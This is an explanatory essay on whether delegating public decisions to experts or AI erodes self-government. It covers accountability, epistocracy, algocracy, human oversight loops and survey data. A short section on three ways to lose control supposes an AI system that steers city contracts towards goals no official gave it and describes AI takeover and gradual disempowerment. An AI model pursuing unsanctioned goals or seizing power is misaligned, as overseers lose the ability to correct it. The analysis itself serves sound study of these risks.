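# Loss of human self-government to AI-run and expert-run institutions

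## Delegation, accountability and self-government: the basic ideas

A people governs itself when its members can shape, understand, contest and reverse the decisions that bind them. In modern self-governing states, people delegate most of these decisions. Voters elect representatives, representatives choose ministers, and ministers pass most of the work to officials, agencies and outside experts. An old worry is that the experts end up ruling, and that the public can no longer name, question or remove them. Artificial intelligence raises a similar worry. Software already helps tax authorities decide whom to audit, and the governments of Albania and the United Arab Emirates have announced programmes to give AI a larger role in public administration. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers disagree about whether such changes take self-government away from people or only alter how they exercise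 it.

A city that has to choose a company to run its buses for ten years could do so in several ways. The elected council could hear the bidders in public and vote. It could leave the choice to a board of transport engineers and accountants, who serve fixed terms and score the bids against published criteria. A procurement official could sign the contract after software has ranked the bids. Or an agentic AI system, meaning one that carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little human intervention, could draft the tender, score the bids, sign with the winner, monitor the service and decide on renewal. Even if all four methods led to the same company at the same price, and the buses ran equally well, the residents' position would differ in each case.

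Shaping the decision means having a say in what the contract is for, such as low fares or a late bus to the outskirts. Residents can have that say under any of the four arrangements, provided that somebody they elect sets the criteria and continues to set them. Understanding the decision means getting reasons that a resident, or someone acting for residents, can test. Councillors give their reasons, good or bad, in a public meeting, whereas the official may be able to report only that the software put one bidder first. To contest the decision, people need somewhere to take a complaint and someone there with the power to act on it. Reversing the decision means being able to undo both the contract and the arrangement behind it, so that a council that regrets setting up the board or buying the AI system can take the job back. An elected council doesn't automatically do well on all four counts.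 For example, if its members vote on a 400-page tender that none of them has read, they can give residents little explanation for their choice.

### Accountability and legitimacy

The abilities to contest and reverse depend heavily on accountability, which Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. The consequences can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, and another body may impose them, as when an ombudsman exposes waste and parliament then puts pressure on the minister. If no consequences are possible, the actor is only providing information. Transparency alone is also not enough, because publishing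 the code of the city's bid-ranking software, for example, would give a forum something to examine without creating the forum.

When the AI system awards the contract, it may produce an explanation on request, but it has no office or career to lose. The accountable actor therefore has to be a person or an organisation, either the agency that deployed the system or the company that built it. If each can blame the other, residents get an explanation but no one is held accountable for the decision.

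Accountability in this sense also concerns decisions already made. Bovens classes consultation before a decision as participation, so the board of engineers could answer fully to auditors and judges while residents had no influence over what the contract was for. Who is in the forum matters too. Vandamme (2019), in *What's Wrong with an Epistocratic Council?*, takes democratic accountability to be accountability to the whole population on equal terms, whereas an expert body may answer only to other unelected bodies. Central banks are a borderline case because they are unelected but may answer to elected bodies. Some theorists count such institutions as democratic because their authority derives indirectly from an elected body, and others do not.

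An institution is legitimate, in the normative sense used here, if it has the right to make binding decisions. Sociologists often use the word differently. *Political Legitimacy* (2010), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that for Max Weber a regime is legitimate when its participants believe in it. If a city's residents trusted the AI system, it would be legitimate in Weber's sense, but their trust would not settle whether it had any right to decide.

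Philosophers answer this question in different ways. Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* describes pure instrumentalists, who look only at results, and pure proceduralists, who ask whether the people affected can follow the process and contribute to it. If the buses are the only result that counts, a pure instrumentalist has to call all four versions of the bus contract equally legitimate. Danaher prefers a mixture. Judging by results alone might justify cruelty to witnesses if it made verdicts more accurate, and judging by procedure alone might justify a plainly harmful decision because everyone had a respectful hearing. Much of the dispute over expert and machine rule depends on how much weight each side gives to results and to procedure.

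### Rule by experts, by the knowledgeable and by algorithm

Technocracy is government by people who hold office because of their technical expertise rather than by winning an election. Alexiadou (2018), in *Technocratic Government and Economic Policy*, notes that some scholars count every expert involved in policy as a technocrat, including elected politicians, while the political scientists McDonnell and Valbruzzi count a minister only if that person has never held office for a party, belongs to none, and has recognised expertise relevant to the post. Even a technocrat in this strict sense can remain a delegate. Alexiadou describes Aart Jan de Geus, a Dutch employment minister whom a Christian Democrat prime minister brought in to carry out reforms that the party's older generation disliked. De Geus had no party career to protect, but a prime minister can usually dismiss a minister, whereas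 the city's board is harder to remove because its members serve fixed terms.

Epistocracy gives more political power to people who, by some test, know more. It might restrict the vote or give some citizens extra votes. The philosopher Jason Brennan has proposed a milder form, an "epistocratic council" that any citizen may join by passing a competency exam and that could veto legislation. All citizens could vote on which competencies the exam should cover, but council members would not answer to the electorate once in office. Vandamme treats this as the main difference from an elected chamber. A state can appoint technocrats and still leave everyone's vote equal, whereas epistocracy openly departs from political equality on the ground that better-informed people will make better decisions.

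Danaher uses "algocracy" to mean a system of government in which computer algorithms structure and limit how people take part in decisions. He adapts the term from the sociologist Aneesh, who distinguished systems in which algorithms constrain what people do from markets, where prices do, and bureaucracies, where rules do. Danaher means the word neutrally, without implying that machines have seized power. By this definition, the procurement official who uses software may already work in an algocracy if the software's ranking determines which bids get a serious reading. Danaher's main concern is opacity, which means that people cannot follow the reasons for a decision even when nobody keeps anything secret. He holds that opacity threatens legitimacy at least as seriously as secrecy does.

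### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for the level of human involvement in an automated system come from debates about military drones. A human-in-the-loop weapon needs a human command before it uses force. A human-on-the-loop weapon acts on its own while a person watches and can override it, and a human-out-of-the-loop weapon acts with no oversight. The Spanish government's open data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), gives civilian equivalents: a doctor who confirms each diagnosis after AI has flagged a possible tumour, a bank analyst who can release a payment the system has blocked, and a building's climate control that runs unattended.

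Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace the image of a loop with a causal test based on what happens if the human does nothing. If no decision is made, the human is in the loop and works as a gate. If the decision goes through anyway, but the human could have stopped or changed it, the human is on the loop and works as a switch. For example, an official is a gate if a bus contract takes effect only with their signature, even if they sign mechanically. The official is a switch if the contract takes effect after ten days unless they object. If the official falls ill, contracts are held up in the first case but still take effect in the second.

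The answer can depend on which step counts as the decision. Danaher's example of an on-the-loop system is a tax authority whose software issues court summonses automatically, leaving human agents to choose whether to carry them out. The agents are on the loop if the decision is to issue the summons. But if the decision is to enforce it, nothing happens without them, so they are a gate by Baum and Laux's test.

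Baum and Laux also allow for control in advance. The council might cap the value of any contract the AI system can sign, forbid automatic renewal, and revise those limits after reviewing a year's awards. Legislatures control agencies in much the same way, by passing and amending statutes rather than approving each ruling. Control in advance may be the only kind that still works when a system acts too fast for anyone to watch.

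Oversight requires a person who is in the right place and has the information, competence and authority to intervene. A checklist on human intervention in automated decisions from the European Data Protection Supervisor, or EDPS (2026), likewise ties effectiveness to how an organisation designs and practises its oversight. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, make the stronger claim that overseeing AI makes people worse at it. People who repeatedly approve an agent's requests stop reading them. They are prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation when their own judgement or evidence should prevail, and with long use they lose the skills that help them notice mistakes. Much of this evidence comes from software developers and older research on automation. It is a good reason not to treat a signature as proof of review,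 but it does not show how often public officials approve errors.

### Three ways to lose control

Writers on AI often fail to distinguish three outcomes that have different causes. One is concentration of power, in which a few people control many important decisions and nobody else can effectively check them. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes the extreme case, where AI lets a tiny group make all the important decisions about the future. In the city example, power would be concentrated in this way if a mayor had quietly set the AI system to favour an ally's company.

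Another is power that AI systems themselves exercise against human wishes. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) defines takeover as AI systems seizing power in a way that leads to human disempowerment. In this case the mayor is as powerless as everyone else, because the system steers contracts towards goals that no official gave it.

The remaining outcome is drift. Suppose that the city adopts the system because neighbouring cities saved money with it, then lets its procurement staff go, and ten years later finds that none of its employees can judge a bid. Nobody plotted this, and the software works as its makers intended. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses a term from the International AI Safety Report, "passive" loss of control, for the case where competition and trust lead people to delegate decisions until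 these grow too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. Kulveit and colleagues named the society-wide version "gradual disempowerment", a step-by-step loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state.

Drift is the hardest of these to recognise, because people tend to look for whoever gained the power that others lost. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that there may be no such party. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which includes changing the goals later. By that definition, residents who want a night bus but can find no one able to change the system's priorities have lost some control, even though the AI has gained none.

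In practice these outcomes overlap. 80,000 Hours points out that some of the dynamics that might let AI systems seize power would also help the people who control those systems to seize it. A city that has drifted into dependence is easier for either to take over. The outcomes still need different remedies. Courts and auditors can restrain a corrupt mayor, but they cannot by themselves correct a system with the wrong goals, and prosecuting someone does not stop a city from drifting into dependence.

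### What keeps delegation reversible

Delegation means giving a decision to another person, body or machine while keeping the power to take it back, and self-government could hardly function without it. Citizens who elect a parliament have delegated lawmaking. Yao (2026) argues in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* that they still govern themselves because journalism, opposition, courts, associations and public argument let them criticise and replace their representatives. Similarly, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that handing decisions to AI is not disempowerment as long as people keep effective decision rights, options for replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

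The council can easily pass a by-law giving itself the legal right to take a decision back, but that right is of little use if no one else can do the work. If the vendor holds all the records and the procurement staff have gone, switching the system off means having no buses. Yao similarly argues that an opt-out is not real if it brings delay, worse service or suspicion. Noticing when to intervene also takes people outside the system who can still tell a good contract from a bad one. Not every resident needs that skill. Yao asks only that enough of it survive among affected people, the officials and professionals who act for them, and the wider public, and warns that if only a handful of experts remain, everyone else may have no usable route to a remedy.

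Yao calls the failure of these conditions capacity dissolution. Decisions remain good while people lose the ability to explain, challenge or repair them, and each successful delegation gives people one less chance to practise that ability. Yao imagines an AI that flawlessly carries out any task someone specifies. People would still have to decide which tasks are worth doing and who answers for the results. The argument is conceptual, and Yao does not measure how quickly such abilities decay. But it is a reason to treat a record of good results as weak evidence that a city could still take back control of its decisions.

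### Where the positions part

Advocates of rule by experts or machines argue that whoever decides best should decide, and that on many questions this is not the voters. Critics reply that people are entitled to reasons they can follow and a share in the decision, and that better results do not make up for losing either. Theorists of gradual disempowerment argue that people have influence largely because institutions need their work, taxes, consent or obedience, and that they will lose this leverage once institutions no longer need these things. Others see the danger in the owners and officials in charge, because automated institutions will serve whoever controls them. Sceptics of all these concerns expect courts, legislatures, firms and professions to adapt to AI much as they adapted to earlier technologies.

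Part of this disagreement is moral, and evidence will not settle it. Someone who thinks that citizens are owed reasons will object to an opaque system even if it never makes a mistake. A good deal of the rest turns on questions of fact:

- Can AI gather and use the scattered knowledge that, according to the economist Friedrich Hayek, no central planner could collect?
- Do central banks and other independent agencies stay answerable to elected governments, and do they decide better than politicians would?
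- When governments automate decisions, do human reviewers catch the errors, and can the people affected get them corrected?
- Do governments treat their citizens worse when they no longer depend on them for revenue, labour or soldiers?
- Does AI spread power by giving everyone cheap expertise, or concentrate it in the hands of those with the best systems?
- Does it make citizens better or worse at informing themselves and arguing with one another?
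- Once an institution has come to rely on AI, how often does it manage to go back?

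## The case for letting experts or machines decide

If the board of engineers or the AI system reliably chose a better bus company than the elected council did, leaving the choice with the council would make passengers worse off, perhaps through higher fares or more breakdowns. Advocates of rule by experts or machines generalise from cases like this. They argue that many government decisions have better and worse answers, and that people who had no say, such as children and outvoted minorities, shouldn't be harmed by the worse ones just so that voters and politicians can keep control. Advocates disagree about how much to take away from politics, and about whether the replacement is better because it is better informed, cannot be bought, or can keep promises that politicians would break.

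### From Saint-Simon to Fresco

In 1819 the French social theorist Henri de Saint-Simon asked readers to imagine that France suddenly lost its three thousand best scientists, artists and craftsmen. He argued that the country would need a generation to recover. If it instead lost thirty thousand princes, ministers, bishops, judges and rich landowners, he thought people would grieve but the state would be unharmed. Saint-Simon proposed a parliament in which engineers and artists would draw up public works, scientists would examine the plans and leading industrialists would carry them out. This would have removed hereditary and idle rulers from politics. His followers also expected that government would mostly stop commanding people and would only manage things.

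Howard Scott and the geophysicist Marion King Hubbert led the Technocracy movement in the United States in the 1930s. Salvo's *How Bot-Driven Governance Threatens to Undermine Democracy*, a hostile account, describes activists who wanted scientists and engineers to replace elected politicians and make government more "rational". They also wanted to abolish prices and give residents equal allowances of certificates denominated in energy, which residents could not save or trade.

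Jacque Fresco, an American designer who died in 2017, would also have removed engineers from power. His proposed "resource-based economy" has no money or trade. Computers linked to sensors would track supplies and needs and direct production, so society would arrive at decisions by measurement without anyone having to make them. Fresco never built such an economy, and economists dispute whether computers could gather the knowledge needed to run one.

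*All Watched Over* (2026) quotes a milder version of the idea from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. He suggests that AI systems might one day distribute resources to people based on the systems' judgment of what makes sense to reward. Amodei offers this as one possibility and says he is deeply uncertain. *All Watched Over* objects that such an AI would be close to a benevolent dictator, and that a model's good character cannot replace checks and balances.

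### Brennan and the right to competent rulers

Jason Brennan's case for epistocracy, *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011), begins with three juries. One ignores the trial and convicts anyway, another convicts because its members believe conspiracy theories, and the third convicts the defendant for being a Muslim. Brennan argues that the defendant has no duty to accept any of these verdicts, even if it is correct. He draws from this a "competence principle", which holds that it is unjust to take people's life, liberty or property by force, or to alter their prospects significantly, through decisions that incompetent or morally unreasonable people make, or that competent people make badly. Even a jury that has decided many other cases carefully may not impose one careless verdict.

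Brennan then applies the principle to voters. Elections, like trials, seriously affect people who cannot opt out of them. To show that many voters fall short, Brennan cites Bryan Caplan's finding that they make systematic mistakes about economics, Scott Althaus's finding that well-informed citizens want different policies from uninformed ones, and Andrew Healy's work showing that voters punish incumbents for bad weather. Brennan proposes allowing people to vote only if they pass an exam, something like a driving test, on basic social science and the candidates. According to the Cato Institute's review of Brennan's later book, *Against Democracy*, the civics part of the US citizenship exam might be used as the test, and people who pass could instead receive extra votes.

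Brennan's main opponent in the article is the philosopher David Estlund. Estlund accepts that some citizens know more than others and that handing the right issues to the right experts would improve decisions, but he denies that knowing better gives anyone the right to rule. A nutritionist may know exactly what someone should eat and still have no right to force them to eat it. Brennan replies that epistocracy does not depend on experts having such a right, only on the weaker claim that incompetent people should not have power over others.

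Estlund also holds that any way of distributing power must be acceptable to all reasonable points of view, and that no exam could meet this standard. For example, a woman who knows nothing about the candidates might vote well by copying a well-informed sister, yet she would fail the exam. Those who pass might share undetected prejudices and so choose worse than the whole population would. For the sake of argument, Brennan concedes that an exam would therefore be unjust, and asks how unjust. He argues that voting ages are just as crude, since some seventeen-year-olds know more than many adults, yet few people consider voting ages a grave wrong. People who fail an exam can also study and try again. He compares universal suffrage to enforcing the verdicts of juries known to be incompetent, which he considers much worse than requiring an exam. If members of disadvantaged groups failed more often,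 Brennan would blame the disadvantage and not the exam, just as we do not blame the rule that surgeons need a medical degree.

Brennan himself worries about who would run the exam. A governing party might use it to disenfranchise opponents, and interest groups might fight to control the agency in charge. Brennan admits that a badly run exam could produce worse results than universal suffrage, and suggests trying it first in one relatively uncorrupt US state, such as New Hampshire. I think this concession weakens the proposal more than Brennan allows, because citizens who lose the vote through a rigged exam also lose their main means of removing the people who rigged it. Moraro (2018), in *Against Epistocracy*, adds that Brennan mistakes competence for trustworthiness. A voter who understands a policy perfectly may support it because it benefits that voter by harming other people.

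### Sætra's magical decision box

Brennan's principle can disqualify a ruler, but it cannot appoint one, and it says nothing in favour of machines. Henrik Skaug Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, supplies a positive argument with three premises:

- Politics should first settle a society's fundamental values, and people should judge policies by those values.
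- Society should adopt the policies that do best by that standard.
- AI is better than people at finding and enacting such policies in certain areas of science, engineering and economic and social policy.

It follows that AI should have the power to find and enact policies in those areas. Sætra does not claim that the AI of 2020 was good enough, but cites early signs such as the AI Economist, a system that found tax policies that raised productivity and reduced inequality in a simulated economy. AI has become far more capable since then, which makes the third premise easier to accept but does not help a society agree on its values.

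Sætra imagines a "magical decision box" to separate the political objections from worries about bad data or predictions. A society finds a box of unknown origin that turns goals and constraints into policies. In rigorous tests, the box clearly outperforms human experts and makes no major errors, but nobody can work out how it produces its policies. Sætra asks whether the society should use it.

One objection is that people need political activity to flourish, as Aristotle may have thought. Sætra answers that most citizens of large states take little part in making policy now, and might find it easier to join a politics concerned only with fundamental values. A related objection is that people will not regard a government as legitimate unless they take part in it. Sætra replies that they could still debate values on equal terms and help design the algorithms. In a project called WeBuildAI,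 people involved in a food donation service helped design its algorithm, and the resulting system was more efficient and seemed fairer to them.

Sætra considers it absurd to say that computers should never make decisions affecting human wellbeing, because that would rule out even brake-assist systems in cars. Sætra thinks the important thing is that some human answers for the decision, either the system's producer or a council that oversees it. Sætra responds to the objection that nobody could follow the AI's reasons by arguing that politicians already depend on experts whose reasoning they cannot follow, and that citizens could judge the AI by its results.

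Two of these replies are weaker than they look. Sætra words the objection about participation as a concern over whether people will *regard* the government as legitimate. This is legitimacy in Weber's sense, and it leaves open whether the government has the right to rule. On transparency, Sætra argues that a decision is transparent by definition if nothing about it is hidden or secret, but Danaher's complaint was about opacity, not secrecy. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* offers Sætra better support by arguing that opacity makes a government illegitimate only where it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public.

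The appeal to results is more persuasive, at least for some decisions. If an AI system retimes a city's traffic lights, residents will know within weeks whether journeys are shorter and accidents fewer. If it redesigns the pension system, the results may take thirty years to appear, and even then nobody can observe what another design would have achieved. An oversight council would have much the same difficulty as the public in judging the redesign.

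Sætra's defence is also conditional. It requires that people keep control of society's fundamental goals, and that there be supervision, backup systems and a way to scale the AI back. The Covid-19 pandemic showed the need for these safeguards when it made many machine-learning models trained on normal behaviour less reliable. In a later interview for the podcast Pondering AI, *The Problem of Democracy with Henrik Skaug Sætra*, Sætra said that every political system mixes technocracy with democracy and advised against going "all out".

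### Can anyone bribe a machine?

Sætra adds that if machines cannot be moral, they cannot be immoral either, and that having no "morally corruptible nature" would give them an advantage over politicians. Albania's government has made a similar claim about its AI minister. The appeal is easy to understand, since Europeans as a whole ranked ending corruption first among changes that would improve their belief in democracy in IE University's *European Tech Insights 2021* (2021).

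Software that scores bus contracts cannot be bribed as an official can, because it has no use for money. But a bidder can still pay the person who chooses the scoring criteria, supplies the data or maintains the system. Sætra accepts that putting AI in power partly means putting its makers in power, and that most of them seek profit. Automation may reduce the number of people worth bribing, which helps if auditors watch the few who remain but could make corruption cheaper if they don't.

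### Why a government might tie its own hands

Economists have a more exact argument for delegation, which holds even if the delegate is no wiser or more honest than the government. In "Rules Rather than Discretion" (1977), Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott analysed time inconsistency, in which a plan that is best today stops being best once other people have acted on it. Suppose a government promises low taxes to anyone who builds a factory. Once the factories are built, it gains by taxing them heavily. Investors foresee this and don't build, so the government would have done better if it had been unable to break its promise.

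Robert Barro and David Gordon applied the argument to inflation in 1983. Workers and firms agree on wages before they know what inflation will be. If it turns out higher than they expected, wages buy less, labour becomes cheaper for firms, and output rises for a while. A government that dislikes inflation but wants more output is therefore tempted to create a surprise. In a simple version of the model, it chooses inflation, π, to minimise

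π² + b(a(π − πᵉ) − k)²

where πᵉ is the inflation people expect, a is the extra output from each point of surprise inflation, k is how far above its normal level the government would like output to be, and b is the weight it gives to output relative to inflation.

Let a = 1, b = 0.5 and k = 4. If the government promises zero inflation, everyone believes it and it keeps its word, its loss is 0.5 × 4² = 8. But once people have agreed on wages, it can do better by creating inflation of about 1.33%. Output rises by 1.33 points and the loss falls to about 5.3. People who understand this will not believe the promise. If they expect 1.33%, the government's best choice becomes 1.78%, and both figures keep rising until they reach abk, which is 2%. At that point the government has no reason to go higher, and because people expected the inflation, output does not rise. The government's loss is 4 + 8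 = 12, compared with 8 if it could have bound itself to zero inflation.

In 1985, Kenneth Rogoff proposed giving the decision to a central banker who cares less about output than the government does. If the banker's b is 0.1, expected and actual inflation settle at 0.4%, and output is the same as before. The government is better off by its own standard, because the loss calculated with its b of 0.5 falls from 12 to 8.16.

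The result assumes that people know what the central banker wants and forecast accordingly, and that monetary policy can raise output only through surprises. The example also leaves out shocks, such as a sudden rise in oil prices. Rogoff included them and found that a banker who cares too little about output will do too little to soften a recession, so the best choice is not simply the person who hates inflation most.

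The delegation must also be hard to undo at short notice. If ministers could overrule the banker whenever an election approached, people would expect 2% inflation again. A parliament can still keep the power to take the decision back by amending the central bank's statute, so long as the process is too slow and public for anyone to use it to catch people by surprise. Delegation of this kind therefore works by making the public's control over one decision less immediate.

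The model's most important assumption for self-government is that everyone agrees on the goal. The government's formula stands for society's interests, and the only problem is how to carry it out. Real people disagree about b. A pensioner living on savings may want it close to zero, while someone who has just lost a job may want it much higher, and the mathematics cannot settle who is right. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* that there is no established science for deciding which goal a society should optimise for. Sætra's box has the same limitation, which is why Sætra leaves the goals to people. Fresco's computers have it too, but his system leaves nobody to choose the goals. Even where a government has fixed the goal, the model cannot show how well actual central banks perform.

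### Does the public want AI to decide?

Older surveys seemed to show considerable enthusiasm. The World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019) reported that a quarter of Europeans would prefer AI to make policy decisions instead of politicians. Two years later, 51% of Europeans in the IE University survey favoured cutting the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an algorithm. Support reached 66% in Spain and 75% in China, but most people in Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden, the UK and the United States were opposed. According to NBC Washington, the sample was 2,769 people in 11 countries, or about 250 per country on average. The wording also favoured the algorithm by describing it as having access to respondents' data "to maximise your interests", which assumed that it would serve them.

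Support is much lower when surveys ask separately about AI replacing politicians and AI advising them. *Democracy by algorithm?* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2025) reports a survey of 990 people in the UK and 2,117 in Japan, conducted in November 2024. Respondents rated their support for using AI to help members of parliament make better decisions, and for "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians", from 1 (do not support at all) to 5 (support completely). In the UK the average was 2.12 for advice and 1.40 for replacement, and nearly four in five people gave replacement the lowest score. The Japanese averages were 2.48 and 2.21, so even advice fell below the midpoint in both countries. British graduates supported AI advice more than other respondents did, and AI decisions less.

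A Rasmussen Reports poll sponsored by the Heartland Institute, a conservative think tank, gives a very different impression. *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* describes the survey of 1,496 likely US voters aged 18 to 39, conducted in October and November 2025. Forty-one per cent supported a proposal to take power from most human lawmakers and give an advanced AI system authority over most public policy decisions, while 49% opposed it. The age limit probably explains part of the result, since younger people were also keener on AI in the British and Japanese surveys. Heartland found the figures alarming and blamed disillusionment with existing institutions.

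Other evidence fits that explanation. In 2025 the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation that runs international online surveys, found that 58% of participants trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests and only 28% trusted elected officials to do so, according to Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025). Trust in AI companies was lower than trust in chatbots, at about 34% in the Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*.

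But people can think AI would decide well without wanting it to decide. In the ninth round of its survey series, the Collective Intelligence Project questioned 1,103 people in 69 countries, and 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. That is close to the nearly 38% that Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reported for the fourth round. Yet when asked how they would prefer to handle community decisions, only 3.7% chose to have an AI decide for them, and only 8.4% chose human delegates. Almost half (49.7%) wanted an AI that would help them understand the issues and leave the decision to them. The participants were mostly young, urban internet users, so the percentages do not describe the world's population, but the gap is between answers from the same group of people.

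Americans make a similar distinction when the decision is about an individual. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a survey of 5,154 adults in July and August 2026. Fewer than one in ten would let an unsupervised AI make the final decision on who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or an earlier date for a medical procedure. About a third would let AI assist with hiring, and about a quarter with parole.

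People may accept AI in government more readily if its share of power is limited. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which more than 60% of the sample approved of giving AI 25% of the weight in decisions and politicians 75%. But candidates who promised to let AI govern have done poorly in elections. An "AI mayor" campaign in Tama, a Tokyo suburb of 150,000 people, lost support after its first attempt and won only 516 votes in 2022.

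Public support also seems to depend on safeguards. Pickering and colleagues describe a British experiment in which Horvath and colleagues (2023) varied the features of hypothetical AI-based public services. People were more supportive when the service was accurate and transparent and offered an accessible way to appeal, and less supportive when private companies were involved.

In the ninth round of the international survey, the Collective Intelligence Project also asked participants to suppose that AI decides more accurately than humans, which is the central premise of the case for machine rule. Even then, 70.6% said that AI should never set a criminal sentence, and 65.8% said that it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. At least 45% of every demographic group agreed that humans should make the decision because they are the ones it affects.

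## The objection that rule without public reasons is not self-government

Suppose a welfare agency pays a disability benefit to anyone whose health will keep them out of work for at least a year. Its officials decide 85% of claims correctly. A new machine-learning system gets 95% right, so the agency lets it decide. Ana applies, and the system rejects her claim. The rejection is correct, because she will be well enough to work within the year, but neither the agency nor the company that built the system can say which facts about her led to the decision.

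If only results matter, the new arrangement is better, because more people get the money the law promises them and Ana has lost nothing she was entitled to. Several philosophers think something may still be wrong, though they disagree about what.

### Why knowing best does not make someone boss

Brennan's opponent David Estlund has the best-known reply to the claim that those who know best should rule. Estlund (2008), in *Democratic Authority*, breaks the case for epistocracy into three premises:

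- Some political decisions are better than others, by standards that do not depend on the procedure that produced them.
- A relatively small number of people know those standards better than everyone else.
- Their knowledge justifies giving them authority over everyone else.

Many democrats attack the first premise by saying that politics has no right answers. Estlund thinks this leaves them with nothing to value in democracy except its fairness, but a coin toss is perfectly fair and would save the cost of elections. Since hardly anyone would accept government by coin toss, people must expect voting to draw at least somewhat on voters' intelligence.

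Estlund also accepts the second premise. Education and upbringing affect political judgement, and admitting this is compatible with owing everyone equal respect. Daniel Viehoff's *Authority and Expertise* points out that if nobody had political expertise, it would be hard to make sense of how people criticise politicians and choose between candidates.

Estlund rejects the third premise, asking, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A surgeon can point to the patient's consent, but most people have never consented to their government.

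Estlund requires any justification of political power to be acceptable to all reasonable, or "qualified", points of view. Even if the pope knows God's will, a state may not coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine, because atheism is a qualified view whether or not it is mistaken. But a Nazi cannot veto a political arrangement by objecting to racial equality, because Nazism is not a qualified view. Estlund argues that for any group said to know best, some qualified point of view will disagree that it does, so the group's knowledge cannot justify its rule.

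The hardest case for this argument is John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. In *Why Not Epistocracy* (2003), Estlund grants that a better-educated population would govern itself more wisely, but it doesn't follow that the educated part of a population should have more power. Graduates, like the people who pass Brennan's exam, may share prejudices that cancel out the benefit of their education. If graduates are disproportionately rich, white and male, a government could give the extra votes to a sample of them that matches the population in class, race and sex. People could still suspect that the sample contains more racists than average, or has a flaw nobody has thought to test for. Estlund imagines, for example, that educated people are more sexually frustrated and therefore vote like puritans. Such suspicions may be wrong, but they are not crazy or malicious given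 the history of privileged groups in power.

The same kind of doubt applies to AI. An AI that has passed every test may still have learned something harmful that the tests did not cover. The doubt may become unreasonable once the results are known, but for a pension system that could take decades.

One reply is that people can also reasonably doubt whether majority rule produces the best decisions. Estlund answers that anyone who singles out some citizens for extra power has to justify treating them differently, and that equal votes single out nobody. The economist Bryan Caplan objects, in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability* (2006), that "because I know best" is a better answer to Estlund's question than "because there are more of us", and that the appeal to general acceptability comes close to assuming democracy from the start. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Estlund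 on Epistocracy* that Estlund has not considered every plausible epistocratic view and does not defeat them all.

The philosopher David Enoch objects that Estlund offers little positive argument for the acceptability requirement and no general account of which views are qualified. Estlund (2009), in *Reply to Commentators*, concedes both points. He defends the requirement as an extension of religious toleration and says that people can judge particular cases without a general theory. This is a fair approach, but it leaves the argument vulnerable to opponents like Brennan, who could say that objections to a well-run voter exam are not qualified.

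Estlund's own account of legitimate power leaves more room for unexplained decisions than his criticism of experts suggests. *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (Estlund 2009) summarises his model, the jury trial. A jailer who privately thinks a convict is innocent must still keep the cell locked. This duty holds even if the verdict is wrong, because trials tend to reach correct verdicts, in a way that can be recognised from all qualified points of view. Democratic laws bind people for the same reason, even when some are mistaken.

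But juries in England and the United States normally give no reasons for their verdicts. The procedure needs a public justification, though each decision it produces may not. Estlund also says he might not want to reject the greater voting power of legislators, judges and appointed officials. If an elected parliament had approved the benefits system after a public trial whose results anyone could check, Ana would have little to complain about under his argument. His argument would count against the system's engineers if they claimed a right to decide simply because their software was more accurate.

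### Danaher's threat of algocracy

Danaher builds on Estlund, who has in mind a stable elite with power over all public decisions. But Danaher, following Lippert-Rasmussen, thinks the same problem arises whenever a state favours a decision-maker for its superior knowledge, even for a single kind of decision, so it can arise with software. Danaher argues that legitimate procedures must allow people to take part in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy because it limits both.

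Danaher separates this from the more familiar concern about hiddenness, that authorities secretly collect and use people's data. Hiddenness is a matter of privacy, and courts know how to deal with it. In 2014, for example, the European Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telecoms companies store data about their customers for up to two years. Privacy law would not help Ana, who may have agreed to every use the agency made of her medical records and still be unable to find out why it turned her down.

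An Amazon warehouse shows how a system can be opaque without being secret. Human storekeepers group similar products, but Amazon's "chaotic storage" software puts each item wherever there is shelf space. Workers know what the arrangement is for, and it wastes less, but none of them could run the warehouse or find their way to an item without the software. Danaher fears that public administration will become opaque in the same way. Governments would start with systems that are easy to follow, have a good reason for each addition, and end up with something that nobody understands.

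Danaher argues that Ana needs to know more than roughly what the system does, which is pick out people who will be unable to work. In his view, a state that coerces people while respecting them as moral equals must let them examine the factors behind its decisions, although not every technical detail. He sees three obstacles to building systems that people could examine in this way. Companies and governments hide how their algorithms work, to protect trade secrets or to stop people gaming the algorithms. Programmers often cannot explain why a machine-learning system produces a given output, because the system derives its own rules from data. And each algorithm works together with many others, so understanding one may explain little.

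This requirement is stricter than Estlund's. A parliament could give reasons everyone can follow for using a system no one can follow, just as it can for using juries. Danaher's argument therefore needs separate support from the claim about moral equality. Someone who thinks equal respect requires only a fair and reliable procedure will reject that claim.

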